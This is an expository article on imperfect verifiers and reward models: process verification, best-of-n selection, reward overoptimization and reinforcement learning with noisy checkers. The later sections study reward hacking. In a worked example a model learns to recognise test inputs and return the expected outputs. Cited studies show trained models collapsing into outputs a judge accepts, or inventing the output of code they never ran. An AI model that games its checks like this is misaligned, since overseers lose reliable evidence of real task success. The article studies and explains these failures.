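Checking each step instead of only the finished answer can exponentially reduce how much a model has to generate. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes D random binary digits and the only correct answer is all zeros. If the checker sees only complete answers, the model has to produce D × 2ᴰ digits on average. If a perfect process verifier rejects each wrong digit immediately, the model needs only 2D on average. For D = 30, that is 60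 digits instead of about 32 billion.

They define a perfect process verifier as one that accepts a partial answer exactly when some continuation makes it correct. In another of their examples, the task is to choose some of D given numbers that add up to a target. Anyone can check a complete choice by adding, but finding a correct one is NP-hard. A perfect process verifier makes the search easy, just as the oracle for satisfiability made it easy to find an assignment. But the verifier has to determine after each choice whether a solution is still possible, which is itself an NP-complete question, so nobody knows how to build a fast one.

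In practice, process verifiers are trained on examples and make mistakes. Botta and colleagues tested whether such a verifier could still help a model if the model could erase its last few tokens when the verifier flagged an error. They trained a small model to complete strings of brackets, and a very simple verifier that spotted errors with about 93% accuracy. On prompts chosen because the model had failed on them, ordinary sampling got 33% right. With up to four corrections of six tokens each, accuracy rose to 92%. The gain was smaller on 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, where errors fell from 240 to about 179.

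They also had CodeLlama, a programming model, write test cases for a simple function. With the verifier, 71% of the requested test cases were correct and distinct, against 66% for the best ordinary sampling settings. A verifier that gave random scores also reached 66%, which suggests that erasing tokens at random doesn't help. The standard error of the ordinary result was about four points, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement.

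### How small errors add up

Step-by-step filtering gives an imperfect verifier many chances to make a mistake. If it lets through a fatal mistake at 1% of steps, a 100-step answer will be free of fatal mistakes 37% of the time, and a 500-step answer less than 1% of the time.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that much milder errors add up too. Their verifier scores a partial answer by its *value*, which is the chance that the model will reach a correct answer if it carries on from there. If the scores were exact, one could choose each next token with probability proportional to

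> (the model's probability for the token) × (the value of the answer with that token added).

This would produce correct answers only, and in exactly the proportions in which the model itself would produce them.

Suppose a model picks each letter at random from *a*, *b* and *c*, and an answer is correct if it contains no *c*. The verifier recognises every *c*, but it gives partial answers ending in *a* scores that are 10% too high. The procedure then chooses *a* about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This bias would be hard to notice in an answer of 100 letters. An answer of 10,000 letters, however, would contain about 5,240 *a*'s, whereas a fair procedure would almost never stray more than 150 from 5,000. For an error of size ε and an answer of length H, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to ε√H until the two sets of outputs barely overlap.

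In another example, the verifier's scores are only one step late. The score for a partial answer then contains no information about its newest token, so filtering has no effect. But the score reflects whether the previous token was a good choice, so a method that can go back could still use it.

### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, treats all partial answers as a tree, with the empty answer at the root and finished answers at the ends of the branches. It walks around this tree at random. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring point, with these weights:

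- adding a token has weight (the model's probability for the token) × (the verifier's score for the longer answer);
- deleting the last token has weight (the verifier's score for the current answer).

If the scores are exact, these weights balance, because the value of a partial answer is the average of the values one token later. The walk is then equally likely to go forward or back. Now suppose the verifier scores the current answer at 0.8, but the average score one token later is only 0.2. One of these scores must be off, and the walk goes back with probability 80%. An overrated partial answer attracts the walk but also sends it away again, and the two effects cancel. (Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced a walk of this kind in 1989 to sample solutions with the help of approximate counts.)

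Rohatgi and colleagues' main theorem has two assumptions. Every score for a partial answer must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, in either direction, and the check of the finished answer must be exact. After a number of steps on the order of

> H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ),

leaving out further logarithmic factors, the finished answers that the walk lands on follow the right distribution to within δ. With H = 100 and scores that may be off by a factor of two, this is roughly 160,000 steps, times the logarithms. The walk may stop at an unfinished answer, so one has to repeat it or use a variant that lingers at finished ones. That is expensive, but sampling whole answers until one passes can take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H.

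In this theorem, the verifier's errors are persistent, meaning that a partial answer it scores wrongly gets the same wrong score on every visit. These errors slow the walk, but it still reaches the right distribution because it compares many scores along the way and the final check is exact.

If the final check is also imperfect, no method can guarantee the right distribution, and persistent errors again limit how close it can get. For that case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result, which also needs the scores to be accurate only on average over partial answers that lead to good results. They show that the walk gives nearly all typical good answers a reasonable chance of appearing, though a person or another program still has to pick them out.

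The first assumption is also stronger than it looks. A partial answer that can no longer become correct has value 0, and the only score within a factor of two of 0 is 0, so the verifier has to recognise every dead end. If a start leads to a correct answer once in a million times, its score must be between 0.5 and 2 in a million. People usually train such verifiers to minimise average squared error, and by that measure a score of 0.001 would count as excellent, even though it is 1,000 times too high. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can succeed if the scores are only guaranteed to be within a small fixed distance of the true values.

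In the experiments, the walk matched the target distribution better than plain filtering on several small tasks, and its advantage on the a, b, c task grew with length. When a small Qwen model wrote Python test cases, the walk came closer to the right distribution of lengths but did no better on the types of data in the tests. It usually needed more computation. The experiments stopped the walk at the first finished answer to save time, and the theorem doesn't cover that shortcut.

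### Later results from 2026

Later papers extend the walk to models that don't write from left to right. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) covers models that fill in blanks in any order, again assuming an exact final check and scores within a constant factor. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) covers models that produce continuous data by gradually removing noise. In its experiments, larger verifier errors meant more rounds of adding and removing noise, but the final accuracy was about the same. The results of several competing methods stayed distorted.

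A walk that takes one step at a time is slow. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse a parallel method, *particle filtering*. It extends N partial answers at once, then copies those whose scores have risen and drops those whose scores have fallen. They prove that its output differs from the target distribution by at most

> √( H² × C × (D + 1) / N ).

C measures how far the right choice of next token can differ from the model's usual choices, and D measures how wrong the verifier's scores are. The method takes about H rounds, compared with H² steps for the walk, and it works even if the scores are accurate only on average. But the bound requires four million copies for an error of 0.1 when H = 100, C = 2 and D = 1. Golowich and colleagues also prove that, as answers get longer, no fixed number of copies is enough for a method of this type that looks only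 one step ahead.

They used 32 on a set of 500 competition maths problems, and did better on most problems than by drawing 32 complete answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The theory doesn't explain this success very well. In tests where the aim was to match a known distribution, more accurate scores gave smaller errors, as the bound suggests. But on the maths problems, verifiers that were *less* accurate by the theory's measure often led to more correct answers. Sampling in the right proportions is a different goal from solving problems, so a verifier may be good for one and poor for the other.

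The distinction between independent and persistent errors also appears in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026), which studies a search that can return to any earlier partial answer and has an estimate of how much work remains from each one. With exact estimates, the best strategy is to keep extending the most promising partial answer found so far. If the errors are random and each new estimate has a fresh error, averaging repeated estimates still allows an efficient search. If an adversary may shift each estimate by a small percentage, no efficient search is possible in general. For example, when 1,000 steps remain, a 1% error can hide any improvement of fewer than ten steps.

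This doesn't contradict the theorem for the walk, which allows persistent errors of a constant factor. The walk uses estimates of the chance of success, and an exact average links each chance to the next, while Azarmehr and colleagues' search uses estimates of the remaining time.

Someone also has to obtain the verifier. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyzes how well a learner with a limited "soundness budget" can acquire one that checks every step. It assumes that some verifier in a known class is always correct, which is in doubt for a legal brief or a research plan.

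Without a reliable final check, a wider search may not help. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that methods relying heavily on a verifier's scores tend to select partial answers the verifier overrates. Its own method uses the scores to guide a random choice between accepting and redrawing each step, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. It keeps several lines of reasoning going and takes a majority vote on their final answers. The vote protects against a mistake in one line of reasoning, but it selects a wrong answer if the same mistake misleads most of them.

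## Choosing the best-scoring answer under an imperfect score

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict. A *reward model*, for example, is a language model trained on people's comparisons of answers, and its score estimates how much people would like an answer. The usual way to use such a score is *best-of-n*, drawing n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. As long as the checker doesn't make huge errors, a larger n always helps, though the answers improve less than their scores do. But with even occasional huge errors, a larger n can undo everything that a smaller n gained.

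### Normal errors

Suppose an answer has true value V and the checker gives it the score S = V + E, where E is the error. Assume V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. V has variance 1, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations better than the model's average answer, and E has variance s².

To find out how much of a high score is real, let c = 1/(1 + s²) and consider the quantity V − cS. Its covariance with S is 1 − c(1 + s²) = 0. When two quantities are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so V − cS averages 0 whatever the score is. Therefore

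> E[V | S] = S / (1 + s²).

If the error varies as much as the true value does (s² = 1), the true value behind any given score is, on average, half that score. If s² = 3, it is only a quarter.

The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54 for n = 10, 3.24 for n = 1,000 and 4.38 for n = 100,000. Scores have standard deviation √(1 + s²), so multiplying by that factor gives the winner's expected score, and dividing by it gives the winner's expected true value:

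| n | Score (s² = 1) | True value (s² = 1) | Score (s² = 3) | True value (s² = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.48 | 1.62 |
| 100,000 | 6.20 | 3.10 | 8.77 | 2.19 |

The true value of the best-scoring answer keeps rising as more answers are drawn, unlike the accuracy of the yes/no checkers above, which hits a ceiling. With normal errors, a high enough score makes it almost certain that an answer meets any given standard. But the rise is slow, because the highest of n normal draws grows only like √(2 log n). At n = 1,000, reducing the error variance from 3 to 1 raises the true value more than drawing a hundred times as many answers.

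### The optimizer's curse

The winning score overstates the chosen answer's true value on average, even if the checker is unbiased on every answer. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it would average about 2.

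The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the top-scoring option is then often the best one. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the disappointment averages 0.54. The original article gave 0.22 for that case, which Smith and Winkler attributed in a 2007 correction to an error in their simulation.

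Their remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how the true values are distributed, and rank the options by the result. In the normal example, this means dividing every score by 1 + s². This corrects the user's expectations, but it can change the winner only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with error variance 3 shrinks to 0.75, while a score of 2 with error variance 1 shrinks only to 1.

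Mudd and colleagues (2026) propose a version of this for A/B tests, the experiments companies use to compare two designs of a product. Companies tend to launch designs whose effects they have overestimated, so the method shrinks each estimate by its own factor.

An adjustment like this is only as reliable as its assumptions. Dividing by 4 is right for normal errors with variance 3, but can be badly wrong for other errors with the same variance.

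### Errors that are occasionally huge

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density is proportional to 1/(3 + x²)², has a heavy tail. Its variance is 3, like that of the noisier checker in the table, but it produces an error above 10 about once in 940 answers. A normal distribution with the same variance does so only about once in 260 million.

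If the errors follow this distribution and V is still normal, the winner of best-of-n does as follows:

| n | Score | True value | True value with normal errors of the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0.35 | 1.62 |
| 100,000 | 65 | 0.07 | 2.19 |

With ten candidates, the two checkers are hard to tell apart. The true value of the top-scoring answer peaks at about 0.88 with just over twenty candidates, then falls back towards 0, the average of all the model's answers, while its score climbs to 65.

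For example, an answer with a score of 10 could be an average answer with an error of about 10, or an excellent one with V = 5 and an error of about 5. Errors above 5 are only about seven times as common as errors above 10, but only one answer in 3.5 million has a true value above 5, so the answer is much more likely to be average. For large scores, the expected true value in this example is roughly 4/S, so it falls as the score rises.

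*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this more generally for answers that score above some threshold. If the error is independent of V and has a heavy tail, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of those answers returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of V and its tail is light enough, the average true value of those answers instead grows without limit, as long as V has no upper limit.

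Whether the error is independent of the true value V matters as much as the tails. In another example from the paper, V is normal, and the checker makes normal errors with variance 4 on mediocre answers (V between −1 and 1) but scores all others exactly. A very high score then nearly always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error, because excellent answers are even rarer than such errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value tends to 0. By my calculation it tends to 1, since mediocre answers near the top of their range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Either way, the average stays bounded.

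Errors that are the sum of many small, unrelated mistakes tend to be close to normally distributed. Heavy tails are more plausible when one fault can add an almost unlimited amount to the score, or when errors multiply. For example, a checker might rank programs by how much faster they run than the original. A program that skips most of the work could then appear a thousand times faster, far more than any real improvement would achieve. Kwa and colleagues mention stock trading, where returns have heavy tails. Capping the score would prevent enormous errors, but in trading it would also give a large loss and a ruinous one the same score.

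They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. A program that searched for high-scoring token strings reached only about 2.6 points above the average. This suggests light tails, but the evidence is limited because the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a sample of 16,000 reveals little about errors that occur once in a million answers.

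### How hard the selection pushes

Researchers often measure the strength of a selection by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the model's ordinary output. If P(y) is the probability of answer y after selection and Q(y) is its probability before, then

> KL = the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over answers drawn from P,

where log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is 0 if selection changes nothing, and it grows as the selected answers become less typical of the model.

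For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the share that an answer beats, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary answer. The best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and log u then averages −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u, which is

> log n − (n − 1)/n.

That is 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.5 for n = 100,000.

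The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Without that assumption, the formula is an upper bound, and the true divergence can be much lower. For example, if a model gives the top answer half the time, selection can at most double that answer's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this levelling-off in examples and proposes a closer estimate. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives similar upper bounds for other measures of divergence.

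A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that selection has done little harm. If a model with the heavy-tailed errors described earlier changes so that one answer in a thousand has an error above 1,000, its average score rises by about 1.5 but its average true value stays the same. The KL divergence is only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers.

### Overoptimization of reward models

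*Goodhart's law* is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in reward models. They needed many judgements of quality, and human ones are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and tracked how the gold score changed.

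The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the change in gold score:

> best-of-n: d(α − βd)
>
> reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. As an illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, and the gain would disappear at about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore optimizes the proxy fairly weakly. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model itself to produce high-scoring answers.

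Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The formula E[V | S] = S/(1 + s²) can't explain the fall, because in it the expected value always rises with the score. It describes only what Gao and colleagues call *regressional* Goodhart, in which selection favours lucky errors as well as good answers. They attribute the fall mainly to *extremal* Goodhart, in which the usual link between score and value no longer holds for unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not expect their results to cover *adversarial* Goodhart,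 in which a model deliberately manipulates the checker, because their models were too weak to do so.

The experiment used GPT-3-era models and a gold reward model in place of a person, so it could not measure errors in the gold model's scores. It also showed that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement.

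Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true values are normal with standard deviation σ, no method of selection with KL divergence K can raise the average true value by more than σ√(2K). For n = 1,000 this limit is 3.44σ, and best-of-n with a perfect score reaches 3.24σ, so the early rise in proportion to d is close to the fastest possible. They also prove that a dataset of M comparisons supports a gain that grows only like √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons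 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates. Each proxy's highest gold score followed the √(log M) curve closely. For the smallest proxy, a log M curve fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

In their theory, the gain levels off but never falls. The proxy in their proof is the average true value given all the comparisons, so it already includes Smith and Winkler's correction. A reward model may not approximate that average well for answers unlike those it was trained on.

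### Coverage and pessimism

Best-of-n can fail even when a checker's average error is tiny. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are good, with a true value of 0.9, and the checker scores them correctly. The rest are worthless, and the checker correctly scores them 0, except for one in every 10,000 of the model's answers, which it scores 1. Best-of-n succeeds if the candidates include at least one good answer and none of the overrated ones. That happens 63% of the time for n = 100, about 94% for n = 500 and 37% for n = 10,000. For n = 100,000 it almost never happens.

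Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the general case. They compare the selected answers with those of some better policy, meaning a rule for choosing answers, possibly at random. Let ε² be the checker's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers. *Coverage* measures how much of the better policy's output the model already produces:

> C = the average of (the policy's probability for y) / (the model's probability for y), over answers y that the policy gives.

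A smaller C means better coverage. In the example, a policy that gives only good answers, in the same proportions as the model, gives each of them 100 times as often as the model does, so C = 100. The average squared error is 0.0001, so ε = 0.01.

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most about

> C/n + ε√n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as n grows, because the candidates become more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because an average squared error of ε² leaves room for an error of ε√n on one answer in n, and a sample of n will probably include that answer. With ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, that is an error of 1 on one answer in 10,000, just as in the example. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the loss really does grow like this.

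The number n has two jobs. It determines how many answers the user looks at and also how strongly the selection favours high scores. Huang and colleagues' alternative separates the two. It gives each answer y the probability

> (the model's probability for y) × max(0, (score of y − λ)/β).

The user sets β, and the program estimates the cut-off λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this rule can make an answer at most 1/β times as likely as before, while best-of-n can make it up to n times as likely. Huang and colleagues call the approach *pessimistic* because it guards against rare answers that score high but may be wrong.

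In the example, their theory suggests β = 0.001, which gives a cut-off of about 0.8. The rule makes a good answer 98 times as likely as before and an overrated one 198 times as likely. Since good answers were originally a hundred times as common as overrated ones, the rule picks a good one 98% of the time. Once the user has drawn enough candidates to estimate the cut-off and apply the rule, drawing more doesn't change that percentage.

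Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the loss is at most a constant times √(Cε²), and that a larger n doesn't worsen this guarantee. No method can do much better in general, since every method loses at least a quarter of √(Cε²) on some problem. But the right β depends on C and ε, which the user usually doesn't know. In the example, a β below 0.00001 would raise the cut-off above 0.9 and leave only the overrated answers.

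The improvement in their experiments was uneven. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they tried 8,192 candidates from the small model Phi-3-Mini. With a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary accuracy, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%, about the margin of error. With two stronger reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, and best-of-n was slightly ahead. These comparisons used the best β they found, and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

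Pessimism also has the drawback of treating a rare answer with an exceptional score the same way whether it is a mistake or a breakthrough. The rule therefore suits a user who wants reliably good answers better than one looking for a discovery.

### Proxies that nobody can exploit

A user might instead look for a proxy that can safely be optimised as far as possible. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies where the proxy scores one higher and the true reward scores the other higher. Improving the score on an unhackable proxy therefore never lowers the true reward.

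They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. If its reward counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable because, although it leaves out the kitchen, it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that is worth more.

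That changes if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and never cleans any other room. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.4 and always cleans the kitchen. The reward for the attic and bedroom is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.4 for the second, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If all randomised policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score near the maximum on the proxy. If there are only finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies exist.

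Their definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. A single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no realistic search would move from the better policy to the worse one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under an ordinary starting policy, and count it as hacked if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By that definition, a search that stops early enough can gain from an imperfect proxy without hacking it.

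### Typical answers and selected answers

These failures all occur because people usually measure a checker's accuracy on a sample of typical answers, while a strong search selects answers that almost never appear in that sample. The normal and heavy-tailed checkers with variance 3 have the same average squared error, and their scores have the same correlation with true value, 0.5. With 100,000 candidates, the normal checker finds an answer worth 2.19, while the heavy-tailed checker finds one worth 0.07.

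Testing the checker on a larger sample may not reveal the problem either. In the example with the overrated answers, a test on 1,000 random answers would find no errors nine times out of ten.

The verifier in the definition of NP does not have this problem because it is sound for every string, so n can be as large as the available compute allows.

Testing an imperfect checker on the answers it scores highest is more informative. One can draw n answers to a problem, keep the one with the highest score, and have a more reliable judge assess it, then repeat this for many problems and several values of n. Each selection needs only one assessment by that judge. The result holds for the model that generated the answers and for searches up to the largest n tested. Gao and colleagues' curve extended successfully from 1,000 candidates to 60,000, but in a test with ten candidates, the heavy-tailed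 checker would have looked slightly better than the normal one.

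## Training a model on an imperfect checker's verdicts

Best-of-n uses the checker's verdicts without changing the model. A developer can also use them to train the model to write acceptable answers more often, usually through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). "Verifiable" only means that a program or another model scores each answer automatically, and such checkers make mistakes.

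In a typical training step, the model writes several answers to one problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then adjusts the model to make answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If the checker accepts two answers out of eight, those two get +0.75 and the others get −0.25. If it accepts all eight or none, every result is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The most common version, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), also divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

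### How errors weaken the signal

Let r be the probability that the model's answer is correct. This is the base rate, which now changes as the model learns. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer with the same probability t and every wrong one with the same probability f. The average reward is then

> rt + (1 − r)f = f + (t − f)r.

The first term is constant, so when t is greater than f, training can raise the reward only by raising r, just as with a perfect checker. The signal is weaker, though, because it is multiplied by t − f. If t equals f, there is no signal, and if t is less than f, training makes the model worse.

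Checker errors therefore harm training much less than search. In the harder search example above, 98% of the accepted answers were wrong, but the same checker preserves 90% of the training signal's strength, because t − f = 0.9. Wrong answers receive most of the reward only because there are so many of them. Each one receives slightly less than the average answer, so on average training makes it less likely. Progress would still be slow, because fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer.

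Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the threshold at t = f. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems, using unit tests to judge each program and then flipping the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 other problems. After 1,410 steps, it did as follows:

| t | f | t − f | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
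| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the program cut off and counted as wrong, making the rewards even less accurate.

The two rows with t − f = 0.3 differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In the simplest version of their theory, r rises at a speed proportional to

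> (t − f) × r²(1 − r)² / σ.

For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, σ is about 0.19 if the checker accepts no wrong programs, and 0.44 if it accepts 70% of them. Learning therefore starts more than twice as fast with the first checker. The formula also gives a learning speed of zero when r = 0, because training can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never writes.

In this theory, errors slow training but don't change the final accuracy, as long as t is above f. The experiment was too short to confirm that. Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that errors do lower the final accuracy when this penalty is used, because they weaken the training signal but not the penalty.

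### Correcting for known error rates

If someone knows t and f, they can undo the errors on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their *backward correction* replaces each reward R by

> (R − f) / (t − f).

If the checker accepts correct answers with probability t = 0.8 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.1, the corrected reward is about 1.29 for an acceptance and −0.14 for a rejection. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and a wrong one receives an average of 0.

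The *forward correction* needs only t. It gives accepted answers the weight 1 − t and rejected ones the weight −t, so the weights average 0 for correct answers and −(t − f) for wrong ones. The model improves because training makes its wrong answers less likely. The correction is useful when t is easier to estimate than f. One can estimate t, for example, by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second checker and counting how many it accepts.

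Uniform errors only shift and shrink the reward, so it isn't obvious why either correction should help. GRPO removes the shift and rescales what is left, which would cancel the corrections if they were applied first, so Cai and colleagues have to apply them afterward. Critics say the benefit is little more than a change in the size of the training steps.

The corrections helped in the experiments. In one test, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% to 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Training a small Qwen model without a correction lowered its average accuracy on six sets of maths problems from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the backward correction it reached 31.2%, and with the forward correction 31.9%. The drop without a correction doesn't fit the simple theory, because the checker accepted correct answers in every format more often than wrong ones.

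The gains were smaller when the errors were those a rule-based checker naturally makes. Such a checker compares the final answer with an answer key and often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. Compared with using the rules alone, estimating t during training and applying the forward correction raised the average by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. Training on rewards from a small model judge did worse than the rules on all four, and lowered the average of Llama-3.2-3B from 12.6% to 8.7%.

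### A shortcut that passes the check

The derivation above assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that a model has two strategies for programming tasks. It can try to solve the task, which works 40% of the time, or it can take a shortcut by writing a program that recognises the usual test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The shortcut never produces a correct program. The checker accepts 95% of correct programs, 5% of failed attempts to solve the task and 80% of shortcuts. Attempts to solve the task therefore pass 41% of the time.

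At first the model takes the shortcut in 1% of its answers. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by e^(0.80 − 0.41), or about 1.5:

| Round | Shortcuts | Correct answers | Accepted answers | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40% | 41% | 6% |
| 6 | 9% | 36% | 45% | 16% |
| 12 | 52% | 19% | 61% | 53% |
| 18 | 92% | 3% | 77% | 76% |
| 24 | 99% | 0.3% | 80% | 80% |

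This checker would have scored well on a test before training, with t = 0.95 and f = 0.06. At the end of training, t − f is still 0.15. Anyone who watched only the reward would have seen it nearly double.

The earlier formula misses this because f is no longer a constant. For a small change in the model, with t fixed,

> change in reward = (t − f) × (change in r) + (1 − r) × (change in f).

Training can raise the reward by making the model give more correct answers or by making its wrong answers pass the checker more often. Wrong answers that pass contribute more to the reward on hard problems, where more of the model's answers are wrong.

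Training can still favor honest attempts if the model gets better at them in time. Once they succeed more than 83% of the time, they pass the checker more often than the shortcut does, and further training makes the shortcut rarer.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues deliberately produced several of these outcomes. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, starting with an exact checker and adding one known fault at a time. Random errors mostly just slowed training.

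Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word was much worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy ended at 0.6% when the word was "python" and levelled off at 64.3% when it was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for the exact checker. Rewarding a word also reinforced whatever usually came with it, so the models did more than add the word to their usual answers. With "Certainly", they opened with a cheerful phrase and then mostly calculated correctly. With "python", they wrote code, never ran it, and made up its output.

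How often the checker erred at the start did not predict how much damage it did. One faulty checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and training levelled off. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it erred less often at the start, but it did more harm, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Wrong rejections were easier to overcome. When the checker rejected every answer in English, even correct ones, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Using the exact checker in one step out of ten largely repaired the cases where training had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it in half the steps. In most cases the models kept the trigger but also learned to calculate correctly.

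Egashira and colleagues planted these faults themselves, and natural faults can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which registered its predictions in advance, studied training with real but weak unit tests. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common during training. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that people could have identified beforehand as having poor tests.

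Model judges have failed more severely. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A model must produce such an answer by chance before training can reinforce it, which is one reason identical set-ups can produce different results.

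### What learning theory says about noisy labels

Learning theorists have compared random and deliberate errors since the 1980s. In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed *random classification noise*. A learner has to find a rule, such as one that separates spam from other email, from labelled examples, but each label is independently wrong with probability η, where η is below 1/2. A rule whose true error rate is e disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

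> η + (1 − 2η)e.

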